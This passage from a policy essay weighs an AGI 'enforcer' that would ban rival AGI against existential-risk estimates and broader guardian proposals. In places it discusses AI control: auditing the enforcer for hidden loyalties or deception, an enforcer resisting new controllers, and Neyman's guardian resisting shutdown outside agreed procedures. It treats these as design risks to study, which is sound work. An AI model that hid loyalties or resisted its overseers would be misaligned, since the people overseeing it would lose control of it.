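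If the controllers published the enforcer's instructions, outsiders would know what it was supposed to do and could object when it did something else. The controllers could publish its goals and the limits on its powers while keeping its detection methods secret to prevent evasion. But a hidden loyalty would not appear in the published text, and controllers who planned a coup could give secret orders.

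Auditors would therefore have to examine the enforcer itself. They could put it in thousands of simulated situations, including some in which one controller orders it to arrest the others, and study its internal computations for signs of deception. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect such tests to work well when the testers are at least as capable as the system being tested, because they can notice any flaw that would reveal the simulation to the system. Under the mandate, people using weaker legal AI would be at a disadvantage, and the only tester as capable as the enforcer would be another copy of it, which might have the same hidden loyalty.

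The most valuable audits would therefore happen early, while the enforcer was still in training and too weak to fool its examiners. Auditors from rival countries could check the training data and code, then keep a copy of each version to compare with later ones. But the same tests would help a dictatorship make sure its AGI stayed loyal, so progress in auditing also makes deliberate lock-in easier.

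An expiry date mainly protects against lock-in by default, and it works only if renewal is difficult. Under American law, a national emergency lapses each year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. An agreement on AGI could instead require a larger majority at each renewal, so that the ban would end unless support for it grew. But the ban might then end while superintelligence was still dangerous, and any country whose vote was necessary could demand major concessions in return.

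The drafters could avoid some of this by setting separate end dates for the ban and for its controllers' terms. The ban could continue while new controllers took over every few years, which would give each group less time to entrench itself. Engineers would have to make sure that the enforcer accepted the change, because an AI whose only goal was to block rivals might resist new controllers who were likely to relax the ban. The old controllers would also have to leave, so the data centre guards, the inspectors and the enforcer would all need instructions, set long in advance, to stop obeying them on the day their term ended.

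## How large the remaining risks are

A long ban would give its controllers more time to entrench themselves, and the other dangers it leaves open would have more time to do harm. A risk that looks small in any single year can add up to a large one before the ban ends.

### How yearly risks build up

Suppose that a disaster has the same chance *h* of happening every year, and that one year's luck does not affect the next. The chance of getting through a single year is 1 − *h*, so the chance of getting through *T* years in a row is (1 − *h*)ᵀ. If the ban lasts *T* years, the chance of at least one disaster in that time is:

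1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ

The Forecasting Research Institute's biological survey gives three values of *h* for a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people: 0.3% as a baseline, 1.5% with highly capable AI, and 0.4% with both highly capable AI and strong safeguards.

| Yearly risk | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years | 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 9% | 26% | 45% |
| 0.4% | 4% | 11% | 33% | 55% |
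| 1.5% | 14% | 36% | 78% | 95% |

The experts forecast only 2028, so the estimates for longer periods are extrapolations. They still show why the length of a ban matters. People have to get through the arrival of superintelligence only once, whether it comes in 2030 or 2230, but they face the risk of an epidemic every year. The share of the total danger that comes from things the ban does not cover therefore grows the longer it lasts.

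The yearly risk will not stay constant, and over a long ban, whether it rises or falls matters more than where it starts. With a separate risk *h* for each year, the chance of at least one disaster in *t* years is 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*ₜ). If the risk starts at 1.5% and halves every ten years, because governments make DNA screening compulsory and vaccines arrive faster, the chance of an epidemic is 23% after 30 years and never rises above 26%, however long the ban lasts. If the risk starts at only 0.3% but doubles every ten years, as legal AI improves and laboratory work gets easier, the chance is 19% after 30 years and 86% after 60.

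Uncertainty about *h* makes the long-run risk lower than the average rate implies. If 0.3% and 1.5% are equally likely to be the true rate, the chance of an epidemic within 200 years is the average of 45% and 95%, or 70%. Applying the formula to the average rate gives 84%, which is too high. Each decade without an epidemic would also be some evidence for the lower rate.

### Ord's table

The best-known comparison of existential risks is in *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. He estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Aird (2020) included the figures in a database of such estimates:

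| Source of risk | Chance by 2120 |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers that people create | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers that people create, including dystopia and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All other natural risks | 1 in 10,000 |
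| Total | 1 in 6 |

If a mandate cut the AI risk to zero and changed nothing else, Ord's remaining estimates would add up to 9.0%, or 8.7% if the risks are independent. Subtracting his AI estimate of 1 in 10 from his total of 1 in 6 gives a lower figure, 6.7%, only because the total is approximate. His separate estimates combine to almost 18%. On these figures, such a mandate would remove about half of all existential risk.

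Nearly all of the other half comes from engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and the group that includes dystopia and nanotechnology. A narrow mandate leaves most of these risks open. Cyberattacks have no separate entry.

The remaining risk of 8.7% per century is about 0.09% a year. If that rate continued, the risk would reach 17% after 200 years, which matches Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for the coming century with AI included. At 0.09% a year, a ten-year ban adds just under one percentage point of risk, even if a safe superintelligence would have removed all the other dangers immediately. If ten years of alignment research lowers the AI risk by more than that, the delay makes people safer.

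### What the calculation assumes

Setting the AI risk to zero is reasonable for a treaty that permits no AGI and holds perfectly, but much less so for a mandate with an enforcer. Ord estimated the AI risk at 1 in 10 by multiplying a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future. If the enforcer is more intelligent than humanity, the 50% becomes 100%. Building it would then reduce the AI risk only if its chance of going wrong were below 10%, half of Ord's figure for the transition as a whole. That is a demanding condition, though the enforcer might meet it because its builders would not face a long race.

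It is also unclear what Ord meant by unaligned AI. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird points out that Ord's estimate might cover only systems that pursue their own goals, or also those that faithfully serve a power-hungry owner. If it covers both, a mandate with controllers would not remove all of the estimated risk.

The ban would change the other risks too. An enforcer could make permanent dystopia more likely, while slower science would probably reduce the danger from nanotechnology. Enforcing the ban could also start a war. Ord guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another, so a ban that made them more likely to fight could undo part of the reduction in risk it achieved. He also assumed that people would respond to these dangers as they grow, and thought the total risk would be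 about twice as high if they did not.

The table is also old, since Ord finished the book in 2019, before covid and ChatGPT. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk, he judged that climate risk had fallen because the worst emissions path now looked unlikely, and that nuclear risk had risen since Russia invaded Ukraine. On pandemics, he noted that companies had developed covid vaccines within a year, much faster than experts expected, but that language models could increase the number of people able to make a pathogen. On AI, he was encouraged that language models had been trained on so much text about human values, but worried that the world's largest companies had joined the race.

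Ord said that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, and even that may be optimistic. The critic James Fodor, whose estimates are also in Aird's database, put the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05% and the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%, more than 10,000 times lower than Ord's broader figure. He warned readers not to take these numbers very seriously. Opinions also change. In 2008, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks gave nanotechnology weapons a 5% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, the same as superintelligent AI, though few people would rank the two equally now.

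### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Ord's table is one person's judgment. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in the human population below 5,000.

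The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The experts put extinction from AI at about 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Removing the risk from AI would therefore lower the experts' risk of extinction from 6% to about 3%, and the superforecasters' from 1% to about 0.6%. This is only a rough guide, because medians do not subtract exactly. Although the experts' estimate of extinction risk was six times the superforecasters', both groups come fairly close to Ord on the share that comes from AI.

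Superforecasters and experts disagreed even more about biology. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, by Bridget Williams and the institute, reports that superforecasters put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01%, while biology experts put it at 1%. For a catastrophe, their estimates were 0.8% and 3%. Only seven biology experts completed the final survey, and the organisers had recruited some experts for their interest in existential risk, so the experts' higher estimates may not represent the field.

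By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both badly underestimated AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%.

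This is a reason to trust the superforecasters' low figure for AI a little less, since anyone who expects AI to improve slowly has less reason to fear it this century. It does not show the experts were right about the danger. People who forecast the short term accurately were no more likely than others to hold any particular view about long-term risk.

The format of the question can also greatly change the estimates. When researchers asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell about a millionfold. The effect is probably smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about small probabilities, but nobody tested this.

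### Newer estimates

The best recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June. The median expert gave a 10% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, it will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The estimate for slow progress was 2%. In the rapid case, the estimated chance of such a catastrophe from any cause was 15%.

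The survey's slow case, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, is the closest to a world under a ban. In that case, the median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI, compared with 67% in the rapid case. If the 2% risk from AI is about 30% of the total, the total is roughly 7%, so slow progress would cut the risk of a catastrophe from 15% to 7%. The reduction is again about half, although the experts were not asked about a ban and were considering deaths, not existential catastrophe.

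Some of the remaining risk would come from AI. A ban that began now would leave in use AI agents that can already do much more than assist, so the 2% figure may be too low in that case.

Estimates of the risk that people lose control to AI vary much more widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because some gave very high figures. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists estimates by individuals, including 50% from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 10% to 25% for a civilization-scale catastrophe, but that range includes harm caused by people and governments,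 which a narrow mandate might not prevent.

The share of total risk that the mandate removes depends on which of these estimates is used. If Ord's other entries stay the same and the AI risk is 5%, a perfect mandate removes about a third of the total. At 50%, it removes 84%. Someone who shares Hinton's estimate can reasonably call the mandate the most important step available, but the remaining risk is 8.7% in both cases.

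### Events that should not be added together

These percentages should not be added up, because the events they cover differ greatly in severity. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people would be terrible, but civilization would easily survive it. Covid killed more than 25 million by Ord's count. To reach the death toll in Bostrom's definition of civilizational devastation, an epidemic would have to kill 12,000 times as many people as the one in the forecasts.

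Comparing the forecasts shows how little we can learn from them about extinction. If the yearly chance of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths stays at 0.3%, about one in nine such epidemics would have to permanently destroy humanity's potential for Ord's figure for engineered pandemics to be right. For the superforecasters' extinction figure, fewer than one in 2,000 would have to cause extinction. One in nine seems far too high unless the yearly risk rises a great deal or some attackers have pathogens much worse than any known today, and Ord may have expected both.

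*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts about harm by 2030. If governments and companies take no new measures, the experts on average gave a 21% chance of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, 18% from the concentration of power, and about 17% from misaligned AI. With practical and affordable precautions, their average estimates fell to 12%, 11% and 9%, respectively.

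That makes the harms a narrow mandate leaves open comparable to the one it is meant to prevent. However, "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or authoritarian lock-in. About ten cyberattacks as costly as NotPetya would reach the financial threshold without threatening civilization, whereas lock-in could affect everyone who ever lives. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also warn that the risks are probably correlated, so adding the percentages would not give the chance that at least one will happen.

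The figures also look high. In the institute's 2026 survey, experts gave at most a 25% chance that any AI-driven event would kill 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2031. A 21% chance that weapons and cyberattacks alone would do much more damage than that seems implausible, even allowing for the wider range of harms that Saeri and colleagues counted.

There is no agreed probability of lock-in. 80,000 Hours guesses that the chance of a lasting totalitarian regime is below 1%, while MacAskill thinks some form of lock-in is fairly likely. A 2015 review of global risks concluded that nobody could estimate the chance that bad global governance would permanently end civilization. All of these judgments are about the world in general, not about what would happen if one group controlled the only AGI and had orders to stop anyone else from building another.

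### Comparing the five harms

Likelihood and severity therefore have to be compared separately. In the table below, "better" and "worse" describe the order relative to a world where several developers or countries build AGI.

| Harm | Likelihood this century | Worst case | Can people recover? | Effect of the order | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 20% to 67% for an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, at constant yearly rates of 0.3% and 1.5%; far lower for extinction | Extinction | Yes, from all but the very worst | Better, because stronger AI arrives later | Good on what AI can do, poor on how many people would attack |
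| Cyberattacks | Almost certain for costly attacks, very low for devastation | Long blackouts in several countries, or nuclear war | Usually | Better, though an enforcer might keep some flaws secret | Good on hacking ability, poor on the worst case |
| AI-supported authoritarian rule | Already happening | Dictatorships that last for generations | Yes, but perhaps slowly | Better on permanence, worse on surveillance | Fair on repression, poor on how long it lasts |
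| Nanotechnology, mirror life and later technologies | Unknown | Extinction | Not from the worst case | Better while science is slower, unchanged for work that needs no AGI | Good on mirror life, poor on the rest |
| Value lock-in by the controllers | No agreed figure | Permanent worldwide tyranny | No | Worse if one AGI is legal, better if none is | Almost entirely argument |

The order would reduce more of the risks in the table than its narrow wording suggests, mostly by slowing AI down. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey supports this for crime and politics. Reported losses from cybercrime in the United States were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expects $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid but $46 billion if it is slow. Losses would still more than double in the slow case, so the order would leave most of the work of reducing cybercrime undone.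 Experts also gave roughly a 25% chance that, under rapid progress, at least two of the eight large democracies in the survey would become authoritarian by 2040. When they were not told to assume rapid progress, they forecast little change.

How the harms rank depends on what a reader counts. Someone who wants to prevent as many deaths as possible by 2100 should rank them differently from someone who cares most about whether humanity keeps a good long-term future:

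| Rank | Deaths this century | Long-term future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biological weapons | Value lock-in by the controllers |
| 2 | Later technologies | Later technologies |
| 3 | Authoritarian rule | Biological weapons |
| 4 | Value lock-in by the controllers | Authoritarian rule |
| 5 | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks |

Biological weapons rank first by expected deaths, mainly because they could cause rare, enormous epidemics. Righetti's model of lone attackers gives a median of 14,000 expected deaths a year in its AI scenario, or about a million by 2100. The superforecasters put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing at least 10% of humanity at 0.8%, which implies more than 6 million expected deaths. The biology experts' estimate of 3% implies about 24 million. Later technologies could be as deadly, but most may be decades away.

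Authoritarian rule ranks third because totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the last century. Even a one-in-twenty chance of repeating that would mean 5 million expected deaths, although governments that can stop protests with software may kill fewer people. It ranks fourth for its effect on the long-term future because the AI that the mandate allows probably could not make a dictatorship permanent.

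Lock-in's rank changes the most, since a permanent regime need not kill many people. It comes first in the long-term ranking partly because the mandate itself makes it more likely, but that judgment is uncertain. A reader who accepts Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and the guess of below 1% for lasting totalitarianism would rank engineered pandemics above lock-in, unless an enforcer greatly increases the risk of lock-in. If the ban permits no AGI at all, lock-in should rank below both later technologies and biological weapons.

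Cyberattacks come last in both rankings, but they would come first if the rankings counted only disruption and financial losses over the next five years, which hospitals and water companies have good reason to focus on.

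## Whether the mandate should be widened, and what each addition requires

By Ord's estimates, a perfect ban on rival AGI would remove about half of all existential risk. An enforcer able to impose that ban could probably reduce the other half too, so its controllers would need a reason to stop it from doing so.

### The case for one task

MIRI's researchers define a pivotal act as an action that will still make a large positive difference a billion years from now. They call this a guarded definition because people have reasons to stretch it. Suppose someone applying for an AI safety grant would rather study how self-driving vehicles put truck drivers out of work. The applicant could argue that unemployment slows growth, which makes countries hostile and more likely to race to build AI. Each step may be true, but this kind of argument can connect almost any subject to the fate of humanity,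 and accepting it would shift money from the hardest problems to easier ones.

The same test applies to disasters. In one example, self-driving cars all malfunction at once and deliberately run down pedestrians. Humanity would survive and carry on, so this would not be an existential catastrophe, however terrible for the victims. By that standard, an enforcer that prevents extinction but ignores such accidents has its priorities right.

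The researchers also compare the future to a deck of cards in which a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a bad one. Dealing the cards slightly more slowly changes nothing important, but a joker that keeps every ace out of play changes the game. An anti-rival mandate that worked would be such a joker. The deck may also contain other cards that end the game, such as a virus that kills everyone or a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove. Either would still make a difference in a billion years. The guarded definition is a good reason to leave most cyberattacks and smaller epidemics to someone else, but not to ignore the worst pathogens or permanent tyranny.

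The engineering argument for a narrow mandate is better. MIRI's central question about limited AI is which pivotal act would make an AI much safer to build if the AI did only that. An AI that doesn't have to achieve anything is easy to make harmless, but most acts that matter require general intelligence, and most goals worth giving an AI depend on complicated human values. An enforcer that only shuts down data centres has to recognise them and avoid hurting people while doing so. To keep the peace as well, it would have to recognise aggression, and to improve people's lives, it would have to judge what makes a life good.

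Suppose engineers have a 98% chance of specifying any one duty correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they have only an 87% chance of specifying all seven correctly. In practice the mistakes would be related, because an alignment method that fails will probably fail on the first duty. Yudkowsky argued that any AI able to stop every rival is strong enough to kill everybody, so most of the danger exists before anyone adds a second duty. A narrow mandate helps a great deal if the AI goes wrong by misreading its instructions, but much less if it has developed goals of its own.

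### Leaving the rest to governments

Scher and colleagues write that "humanity can probably survive" the other AI harms, but they think a long halt would be necessary even if alignment turned out to be easy. Power concentration, misuse and mass unemployment are, in their view, also problems of unknown difficulty, and world leaders will want at least several years to work on them. The hope is that governments, courts and companies can handle these problems if no one is about to build a superintelligence.

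Part of their own paper counts against this hope. Some people would rather build defences than stop AI, and Scher and colleagues reply that certain technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour attackers too strongly. They add that engineers might eventually secure all critical computer networks, but attackers would probably have capable AI before the work was finished. They are talking about advanced AI, which the ban would delay, but a virus is just as hard to defend against if its makers used a weaker AI or none.

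Time alone may not be enough either. Bostrom points out that during the Cold War, everyone accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger. Eliminating most of the weapons would have greatly reduced that danger and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. Yet after decades of effort, the superpowers had made only limited cuts. Scientists responded much better to mirror life, but hardly anyone was profiting from it or relying on it for security. Governments given extra time will probably use it best where few powerful people have anything to lose, so they are more likely to require screening of DNA orders than to limit their own surveillance.

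### Whether the narrow order is really narrow

In August 2025, Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about AI risk, argued that the usual pivotal act leaves out its most important part. If an AI destroyed the world's GPUs, people would want to build more, and they would rise up against the ban unless they understood and accepted the reason for it. The AI would therefore have to suppress humanity for as long as the ban lasted.

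Barten would prefer an AI that is about to become superintelligent to demonstrate its abilities without harming anyone, explain the danger, and switch itself off. People could then choose to regulate AI and hardware. This would leave no enforcer for anyone to capture, but it relies on governments choosing regulation, and a demonstration of overwhelming power could persuade some of them to build their own AI instead.

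The charge of suppression is convincing against one group that acts in secret, but weaker against a treaty that parliaments have debated and approved, since most people don't feel oppressed by laws against private nuclear weapons. But consent can fade. People born fifty years into a ban, who had never seen a dangerous AI, might reasonably ask why inspectors were still allowed to enter their laboratories.

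If the charge is right, it also weakens the case for keeping the mandate narrow. An enforcer that watches laboratories and overrules governments for decades would take away little extra freedom by also looking for biological weapons. But each new duty gives the enforcer's controllers another excuse to use those powers.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a far broader guardian. Goertzel, an AI researcher, imagined an AGI about as far above people as people are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in people's homes. Its builders would give it seven goals, each of which calls for difficult judgements:

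| Built-in goal | What the AI would have to judge |
|---|---|
| Strongly avoid changing its goals | Whether a new understanding of a goal counts as a change |
| Strongly avoid changing its own intelligence quickly | How fast is too fast |
| Hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | Which AI should take over |
| Help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity of basic goods | What counts as a disease, and which deaths are voluntary |
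| Prevent technologies that threaten its ability to pursue its other goals | Which inventions might weaken it years later |
| Strongly avoid acts that a strong majority would oppose if they knew in advance | What billions of people would think of a plan they have never heard of |
| Stay open to thoughtful people's suggestions that it is misreading its goals | Which critics are thoughtful |

Goertzel argues that nobody can halt technological progress, that it lets people do more damage with less skill and money, and that human regulators can't keep up. He also thinks a permanent limit on technology would be undesirable, and that a nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably turned out well. A temporary nanny would give people time to work out how to build that superintelligence. He calls the idea odious, but says the same of government, which he considers necessary.

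He admits the figure of 200 years is arbitrary. If researchers solved the problem after 20 years, he says, people would have to wait another 180, although his own list would allow an earlier handover. If they had not solved it by the end, they could launch the nanny again. A later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a nanny that prevents superintelligence forever. The time limit is better than none, but it doesn't test whether the successor is safe, and the goal requires only that the successor be more intelligent.

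Goertzel also considers the objection that the builders might secretly program the AI to obey only them. He replies that others might then capture and torture them for the password, and that an open, democratic, international project would make such a trick less likely. This reply describes the danger more than it solves it. Asked what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw just after the launch, he answers "Oops." His honest answer is a strong argument against giving an AI broad duties that nobody can correct.

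In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in programming a fully friendly AI. The right-hand column of the table shows why. Goertzel's design avoids the very hard problem of keeping an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself into something vastly more intelligent. But the nanny would still need to understand human values well enough to control the world safely. People who could build it might be close to building the friendly superintelligence they wanted in the first place.

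Much of this objection also applies to a narrow enforcer, which must follow its builders' intentions without doing damage along the way. But it does not have to decide which deaths are voluntary, so it avoids some of the hardest questions about values.

### The night watchman

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), the alignment researcher Eric Neyman proposes a guardian with fewer duties than Goertzel's but many more than an anti-rival mandate would give it. The name comes from the night-watchman state, a minimal government that does little beyond protecting people from violence and theft. The philosopher Robert Nozick popularised the idea, and Neyman applies it to relations between countries. He imagines the guardian as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China.

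The guardian would prevent invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterrorism, but would leave ordinary crime to national police. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would warn Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia invaded anyway, the guardian would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. It would also stop rival superintelligences, or audit them to make sure they would not do what it exists to prevent. Unlike Goertzel's nanny, it would keep improving itself, so that other people could safely build stronger AI over time.

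Several duties protect the long-term future. The guardian would resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims unless they followed procedures agreed in advance. It would prevent AI-enforced dictatorships and other kinds of permanent lock-in. It would also stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early. Neyman compares such claims to an imagined treaty from 1700 in which England gave the other great powers its parts of Canada in exchange for the rest of the galaxy. Nobody in 1700 could have known what they were giving away, and nobody had the right to decide for everyone born later.

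The guardian would even prevent extortion and other underhanded tactics in negotiations between countries. This duty looks like a mistake, because governments constantly use threats to get their way, and an AI that had to separate fair from unfair pressure would have a say in almost every treaty.

The major powers could change the guardian's duties or retire it, but only by consensus. Neyman does not want the rule to name the United States and China, because they may matter much less in a hundred years. Someone would then have to decide which countries counted as major powers. For unclear cases, he suggests a body like a court, or instructions to predict what a chosen panel of people would agree on.

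He is optimistic that governments could agree on all this, and points to the American Constitution, whose drafters compromised because every state wanted a union. One of those compromises prevented Congress from banning the slave trade for twenty years. He accepts that China might similarly demand an exception for Taiwan. The guardian would then be powerful enough to protect the people of Taiwan but would be under orders not to.

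One reader of the proposal asked who could step in if a state began killing an ethnic minority that was trying to secede. Another noted that war is now the last resort when negotiations fail, so a ban would make whatever replaced it extremely important. A third doubted that any major country would give up the option of invasion, and thought that adding so many duties could cause an agreement to fail when one covering only rogue superintelligence might have succeeded. This last objection is a good political reason to keep the mandate narrow, though it hardly applies to bioterrorism, which no government wants to suffer.

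Neyman assumes that researchers have basically solved alignment before anyone builds the guardian, so the proposal doesn't answer Muehlhauser and Salamon. It describes what people might do with an aligned superintelligence.

### Preventive policing without an AGI

Bostrom proposes two remedies for dangerous technology, preventive policing and stronger global governance, and neither requires an AGI. A general defence would need both. Policing could stop someone from making a terrible weapon at home, but would not prevent an arms race between governments. Better policing might even make wars worse, because it has helped modern states to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

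Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far the policing might have to go. Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI analyzes the recordings. If it flags something suspicious, an officer reviews the video and can question the wearer or send police or a drone. The software blurs intimate body parts, and it hides faces unless they are needed for an investigation. He calculates that at about $140 per person each year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output.

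None of this requires AI that a narrow mandate would ban, and some governments would gladly buy it. Bostrom acknowledges that it could shield despots from rebellion, and that a world government would be a single point of failure. If the wrong group captured that government, political progress might end permanently. He doesn't say whether the protection would be worth the risk.

He does suggest building such a system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, because it would take years to build and a dangerous recipe could spread online within hours. But a future government could switch it on for its own reasons, and the people who built it might no longer be able to object.

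### What each new duty would involve

Every duty added to the mandate requires the enforcer to monitor more activity, to be able to stop what it finds, and to tell harmful activity from harmless activity. All three requirements vary greatly from harm to harm.

| Added duty | What the enforcer must observe | What force it needs | Hardest judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent biological attacks | DNA orders, laboratories and some purchases, perhaps homes later | Blocking deliveries, closing laboratories, arrests | Whether work on a virus is meant to cure or to kill |
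| Prevent cyberattacks | Software flaws and traffic on private networks | Repairing or disconnecting other people's computers | Whether an intruder is a criminal, a spy or a hired tester |
| Prevent authoritarian rule | Police, prisons, courts, elections and the press in every country | Overpowering a government and its army | When a government's use of power becomes illegitimate |
| Prevent nanotechnology weapons, mirror life and later dangers | Research in many fields, including small laboratories | Stopping research and destroying samples | Whether something nobody has built would be disastrous |
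| Prevent lock-in by the controllers | The controllers' private plans and orders | Disobeying or removing its own controllers | When its lawful masters have become usurpers |

Stopping cyberattacks requires the least physical force, but the enforcer would have to enter an enormous number of private systems and risk breaking the machines it repaired. Helping volunteers patch open-source software would achieve part of the benefit without giving the enforcer a right to enter private systems.

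For later technologies, the enforcer could work from a list of what to block. Mirror life is easy to add because scientists have described it and many agree that nobody should make it. Adding "anything that might devastate civilization" would cover unknown dangers, but it would also let the enforcer, or its controllers, halt almost any research they disliked. A list that experts update in public would miss some dangers but be much harder to abuse.

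### Bioterrorism and tyranny compared

Preventing biological attacks is the strongest candidate for an added duty. Bostrom's argument supports policing only acts that a very large supermajority condemns, and almost everyone condemns releasing a deadly virus. The forbidden act is physical, and inspectors can list many of the materials and pathogens involved. Most attackers would also be weaker than the police, and their own governments would usually want them caught.

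Even here, watching everyone would work badly. Righetti's estimates imply about one serious attempt by a small group every 20 years if AI gives substantial help. A system that watched 8 billion people and wrongly flagged one in a million each year would raise 8,000 false alarms a year, or 160,000 for every real attempt. Bostrom imagines the public accepting the imprisonment of a hundred innocent people for each real plotter, but only after bombs have destroyed several great cities. Watching DNA suppliers and the laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens makes more sense because it involves far fewer people.

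AI inspectors might also intrude less than human ones, who would remember any family secrets they came across. A reader of Neyman's proposal suggested that an AI could search for self-copying weapons, report only those, and then have its memory erased so that it could not pass on anything else it had seen. Another reader replied that people would have little reason to believe the searches were so limited, and that governments would be tempted to use them for other purposes. Outsiders would therefore need a way to check what the AI reported and whether its memory was erased.

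A ban on authoritarian rule lacks nearly all of these advantages. The offenders are governments, some of which would have to sign the agreement. Many citizens support leaders whom others call tyrants, so there is no near-universal agreement about who is guilty. Repression also develops gradually, and a government can extend a state of emergency, replace some judges and buy a newspaper without any one step clearly crossing a line. If the enforcer waited for a clear violation, it might need a war to remove the government, but if it acted early, it would sometimes overthrow governments that voters could have replaced.

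The drafters could add a narrower duty to prevent genocide. Mass killing is much easier to define than authoritarian rule, and this duty would address the worst of what totalitarian governments have done. It would still require force against states, and governments would argue over whether a civil war counted. An easier addition would bar the enforcer from giving governments information about citizens unless it concerned a forbidden AI project. This rule would not free anyone from a dictator, but it would prevent enforcement of the ban from supplying dictators with other information about their citizens.

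### Why no extra duty restrains the controllers

A line telling the enforcer to prevent anyone, including its controllers, from ruling permanently would not reliably prevent lock-in. Controllers who can change the enforcer's instructions could delete the line before a coup. If nobody could change the line, the enforcer itself would become the permanent ruler on that point.

Neyman's amendment rule lies between these extremes. Because the major powers must all agree, one government could not turn the guardian against the others. Like other forms of shared control, though, the rule would not protect outsiders if the major powers acted together. It also depends on safeguards that make the guardian follow it, and those would have to exist before anyone added a duty to the mandate that relied on them.

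Wider duties can also make a takeover easier. An enforcer that looks for germ weapons needs access to laboratories, and one that prevents invasions needs the means to defeat armies. Whoever controls the enforcer could use both against their opponents.

Ord estimates the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. If adding biology to the mandate halved that risk, it would remove roughly 1.7 percentage points. The addition would do more harm than good if it raised the combined chance of permanent tyranny and a fatal error in the AI by more than 1.7 points. Nobody can measure that increase, but a small group with the world's only AGI and a right to search every laboratory could plausibly add that much. The benefit would also be smaller if compulsory DNA screening and better vaccines would have removed much of the pandemic risk anyway.

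### Separate institutions for separate harms

The gaps can be closed without giving all the work to the enforcer. Neyman mentions a version with several AI systems, one for biological threats, another for unsafe AI and another for negotiation between countries. He also suggests dividing the work by function, so that one system proposes an action, another checks that the rules allow it and a third carries it out. Both arrangements would help only if different people controlled the parts, because systems that answered to the same committee could all follow the same improper order.

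Human institutions could do much of this without an AGI. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already sends inspectors to chemical plants. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors, so a biological inspectorate would fill a gap. Bostrom adds narrower measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories, licences for amateur biologists, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone own a synthesis machine. None of these would stop every attacker, but they require much less power than a worldwide guardian.

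Dividing the work among institutions also limits the damage if one of them fails. A government that captured the biological inspectorate would gain access to laboratories but not to the AGI, the chip register or an army of drones. However, a threat that concerns several institutions can go unaddressed. If scientists designed a mirror cell with legal AI and built it in a private laboratory, an AI regulator, a biological inspectorate and a national science agency might each assume that another was dealing with it.

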